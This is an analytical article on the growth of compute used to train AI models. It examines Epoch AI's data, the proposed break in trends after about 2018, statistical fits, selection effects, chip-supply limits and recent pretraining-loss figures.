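Additions and revisions to the database have since removed most of that jump. Epoch AI now lists Seq2Seq, a Google translation network from September 2014, at 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about eight times OpenAI's original estimate. It lists SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP, and AlphaGo Fan only slightly higher, at 3.8 × 10^20. In the current table, the compute of the largest training run grew almost 90-fold between June and December 2014, so if there was a jump, it came about a year before AlphaGo. From SNM-skip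 to Google's translation system of September 2016, record compute doubled every 4.9 months, close to the ordinary rate for the period.

The revision of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP matters even more. With this figure, GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23, used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero instead of 1.5 times as much, and the stall that Lyzhov found disappears. The new figure probably counts only the training of the network and leaves out the self-play games. Whether the record had a three-year plateau depends on whether "training compute" is defined to include those games.

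### How well has the two-trend account held up?

Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends to one because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017 and because the large models seemed to reflect a drastic change in funding. On funding, they cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These sums were large for their time, but they fall by a factor of eight in three years, which fits a few expensive showcase projects at least as well as the start of a steadily growing trend.

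Sevilla and colleagues write in the paper that they are "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". In their online summary, they call the three eras one of the paper's "more speculative" contributions and ask how anyone could be sure that the large-scale trend was not noise.

Later models can be used to check the large-scale trend line, which stood at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022. Doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached 2 × 10^24 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 1.4 × 10^25 by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26, about 10 and 35 times the line's values. The very largest models normally lie somewhat above the line because it describes a typical large model. Yet even at the fastest growth rate inside the published interval, Grok 4 would be at about 16 times the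 line's value.

In 2024 Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 rule with a simpler one based on the ten largest models at any time. The new rule is less sensitive to outliers and to the number of small models in the database. The old rule, applied to the enlarged database, gave growth of 3.7 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, compared with 2.3 times a year for 2016 to 2022 in the original paper. The term "large-scale" is still in use, but Rahman and colleagues apply it to any model above 10^23 FLOP. AlphaGo Fan, the supposed start of the large-scale trend, is below that threshold by a factor of more than 200.

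## Has growth at the frontier slowed since about 2018?

Lyzhov's stalled record and the slow "large-scale" line both suggested a slowdown among the largest training runs, but neither analysis statistically compared a slowdown with steady growth. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, made that comparison with Epoch AI's data, keeping only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line scored 32 BIC points better than a straight one, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, a related score that penalizes extra parameters less, Lohn put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. Together the two scores imply a sample of about 40 models.

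The search for a break date could hardly have produced a gap that large, but the 10% rule might have contributed to it. Under that rule, one unusually large model raises the threshold for every model after it. Estimates at the time put AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP, so later models needed more than 10^22 FLOP to enter the sample. The later trend line therefore starts high, which makes subsequent growth look slow.

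Lohn also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models: about 250 days between GPT-1 and GPT-2, 500 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 1,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The pattern ended with GPT-5, which came about 880 days after GPT-4.

### All models and the largest models

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, while the 2022 paper had 98 from 2010 onwards. The 2024 analysis compared a straight line with a kinked fit, a discontinuous fit and a hyperbola, and repeated each fit on 1,000 resamples of the data.

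For all notable models together, the straight line had the best BIC score, with growth of 4.1 times a year (3.7 to 4.6). The kinked fit scored 6 points worse and beat the line in 42% of resamples. The interval for its break date ran from November 2013 to October 2023. Its interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. The upper figure is absurd because only about ten models follow a break in late 2023, all released within a few months of each other, and almost any slope can fit so few points over so short a period.

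For frontier models, the ten largest at any time, both fits with a break beat the straight line in every resample. The hyperbola, in which growth keeps speeding up, did much worse than the line. The size of the slowdown depends on the type of break and on whether the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Sample and fit | Growth after the break (times a year) | Break date | BIC advantage over a straight line |
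|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo, kinked | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) | January 2018 | 38 |
| With AlphaGo, discontinuous | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.3) | June 2018 | 44 |
| Without AlphaGo, kinked | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | January 2018 | 21 |
| Without AlphaGo, discontinuous | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.0) | August 2018 | 19 |

(Epoch AI labels these intervals 90% in some places and 80% in others.)

Epoch AI prefers the kinked fit without AlphaGo, which gives a recent growth rate of 4.2 times a year. In its text, it also describes the kinked fit as the best one when the sample includes AlphaGo, with growth of 3.3 times a year, but its own table and a footnote contradict this. On that sample, the discontinuous fit scores 6 points better and has a lower cross-validation error. The largest slowdown in the table therefore comes from the weaker of two fits to a sample with two known outliers.

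The tables do not give growth before the break. The nearest figure is 6.9 times a year for frontier models from 2010 to June 2020. A fall from 6.9 to 4.2 lengthens the doubling time from 4.3 months to 5.8 and lowers the slope by about 0.2 OOM per year. In the last row of the table, the interval for recent growth includes 5.3 times a year, the rate estimated for the whole period without a break, so this fit is also consistent with a much smaller change.

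Cross-validation supports the break less strongly than BIC does. Without the AlphaGo systems, the average squared error on left-out models was 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the kink and 0.54 for the discontinuous fit. Under the rule Epoch AI used when it kept the straight line for Google DeepMind's models, the discontinuous fit would fail here and the kink would only narrowly pass.

Epoch AI also varied the number of models that count as the frontier from 5 to 20. Overall growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, and the discontinuous fit beat the line in every resample at each frontier size. This check probably included the AlphaGo systems, because the BIC advantage for the top ten was 40, about twice the figure without them. The check shows that the choice of ten models matters little, but not how much the outliers contribute.

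### Could the selection rule create a slowdown?

A running top ten may make steady growth appear to slow, though neither Lohn nor Epoch AI considers this effect. When a database holds few models, almost every new one ranks among the ten largest, so the "frontier" lies close to the average. As the database grows, only increasingly exceptional models qualify. Frontier compute therefore grows faster than compute in the field as a whole, but by a margin that shrinks over time.

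Suppose compute in the whole field grows a steady 0.6 OOM per year, and models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Suppose also that the database gains 5 models a year in 2010, 25 in 2018 and 50 in 2024, totaling roughly the 333 in Epoch AI's sample. The average model in the running top ten would then be 0.24 OOM above the trend in 2010, 1.05 in 2018 and 1.37 in 2024. Selecting the top ten would therefore add 0.10 OOM per year to frontier growth before 2018 and 0.05 afterwards.

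The result is an apparent slowdown of 0.05 OOM per year where none took place, about a quarter of the slowdown in the real data. Widening the scatter to 1.8 OOM would raise the apparent slowdown to 0.09 OOM per year. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that selection accounts for some, but probably not all, of the real slowdown. Changing the size of the top group does not remove the problem, because the threshold for inclusion rises in the same way for a top five or a top twenty.

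### The break in language models

Language models show another way a break can arise without any change in the largest runs. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, to May 2024, and a straight line fit this trend best. But for the ten largest language models, both models with a break fit better than a straight line in 98% of resamples. The break came in June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

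Epoch AI explains this as catching up. Language models started far below the largest systems of other kinds, such as game-playing programs, and grew quickly as the method became popular. Once they were the largest models in AI, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. The date fits this account well, since OpenAI released GPT-3, then the largest model of any kind, in late May 2020.

Growth after the break was 5.0 times a year in the kinked fit (3.1 to 7.3) and 6.7 in the discontinuous one. Their BIC scores differ by less than a point, so the data give no reason to prefer either fit. In both fits, the rate of 9.5 times a year was a poor predictor of future growth by 2020.

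### Why growth might have slowed

Epoch AI suggests that developers before 2018 could scale up quickly on small GPU clusters because their experiments had used far less computing power than was available. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get. Google's translation system had come close to that amount of compute by September 2016, which roughly fits the timing of the slowdown, but Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation.

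Lohn put more weight on cost and diminishing returns. On a set of programming problems, increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the success rate from about 65% to 75%, and a trillion dollars would have raised it only to about 90%. Lohn concluded that companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending.

If developers had used up spare capacity, as Epoch AI suggests, growth should settle at a new, lower rate. If they were growing more reluctant to spend, it should keep slowing. Training costs have kept rising, by about 3.5 times a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. That favours Epoch AI's explanation, at least for the years since 2023.

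### Checking the rates against later models

Epoch AI also extrapolated from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table adds three extrapolations from the same starting point, two at the growth rates Epoch AI found in data from before GPT-3 and one at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time.

| Assumed growth (times a year) | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (notable models to June 2020) | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
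| 4 | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9 (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 11.5 (doubling every 3.4 months) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The actual models fall between the rows for 4 and 5 times a year. The data behind those rates included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so this is not an independent test. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had only the rates of 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, and the faster one gives more than five times Gemini Ultra's actual compute. OpenAI's rate gives predictions about 14 times too high for GPT-4 and more than 30 times too high for Gemini Ultra.

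### The trend in 2025 and 2026

The dashboard still shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. It tracks the five largest models instead of the ten largest, so a small difference from the 2024 figures means little. It also shows a total increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at that rate, so the estimate probably includes little data from 2026.

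The record for training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which was still the largest known training run in mid-2026. This is the same as Epoch AI's preferred rate for the period after 2018. At that rate, the record would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. No public estimate is close to that figure, but developers may have trained such a model without disclosing its compute.

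Some of the best-known models have not followed the trend. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI researchers expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, to more than GPT-4.5 used.

In December 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. These models used at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute, yet Anthropic said some of them had advanced the frontier of capabilities. The compute trend for the most capable models would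 therefore differ from the trend for the largest.

The statement covers only most of the models, and the largest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's next very large run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that were the world's largest run, the record would have grown only about twofold a year since Grok 4. Nesov also notes that some of these counts may refer to 8-bit arithmetic and others to 16-bit. Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, so switching formats could change a FLOP count by more than most estimation errors would.

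The supply of chips gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. For the compute used in the largest training runs to grow 5 times a year, those runs must take a larger share of that capacity or last longer. The product of share and duration would have to rise 1.5-fold every year, or about tenfold in five and a half years. Neither can keep rising, because the share cannot pass 100% and a developer that wants new models every few months cannot train each one for years.

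New supply is also growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that rate holds, growth in total capacity will fall towards it. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so developers cannot quickly make up a shortfall. The largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of only about 2.2 times a year. Even so, the trends in training are likely to continue through 2030, according to the dashboard.

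If a slowdown has already begun, the usual methods would not detect it for some time. Suppose frontier growth fell from 5 to 2.5 times a year, with ten new frontier models a year scattered by 0.7 OOM around the trend. After one year, the old line would be only 0.3 OOM too high, and BIC would not favour a kink until about two and a half years after the slowdown began. Epoch AI requires at least ten models on each side of a break, and models without a compute estimate do not count, so detection takes even longer when companies keep their compute secret. Secrecy can also create a false slowdown if the largest runs are the most likely to be missing from the data.

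### Does the drop in pretraining loss point to a change in compute?

OpenAI has published a different measure of its progress, pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave figures for 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fitted a kinked line to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

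Steady growth in compute cannot explain a sevenfold speed-up. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and that OpenAI's compute had been growing fivefold a year, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude. The speed-up would then require compute to grow by about 5 orders of magnitude a year, or 100,000 times, which no supply of chips could support. Under scaling laws, the required growth would be even higher, because each further tenfold increase in compute normally lowers loss by less than the one before.

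A stall followed by a catch-up is much more plausible. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. This fits gw's account, but we can't tell from loss figures whether a model improved through larger training runs or better methods.

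Measurement problems may also partly explain the break. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, that OpenAI's test sample is small, and that the figures may not allow for a change in how the models split text into units. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems caused the whole drop.

Even a perfect loss curve would leave out the compute spent on reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If developers moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, their loss curves could flatten while their total training compute kept growing.
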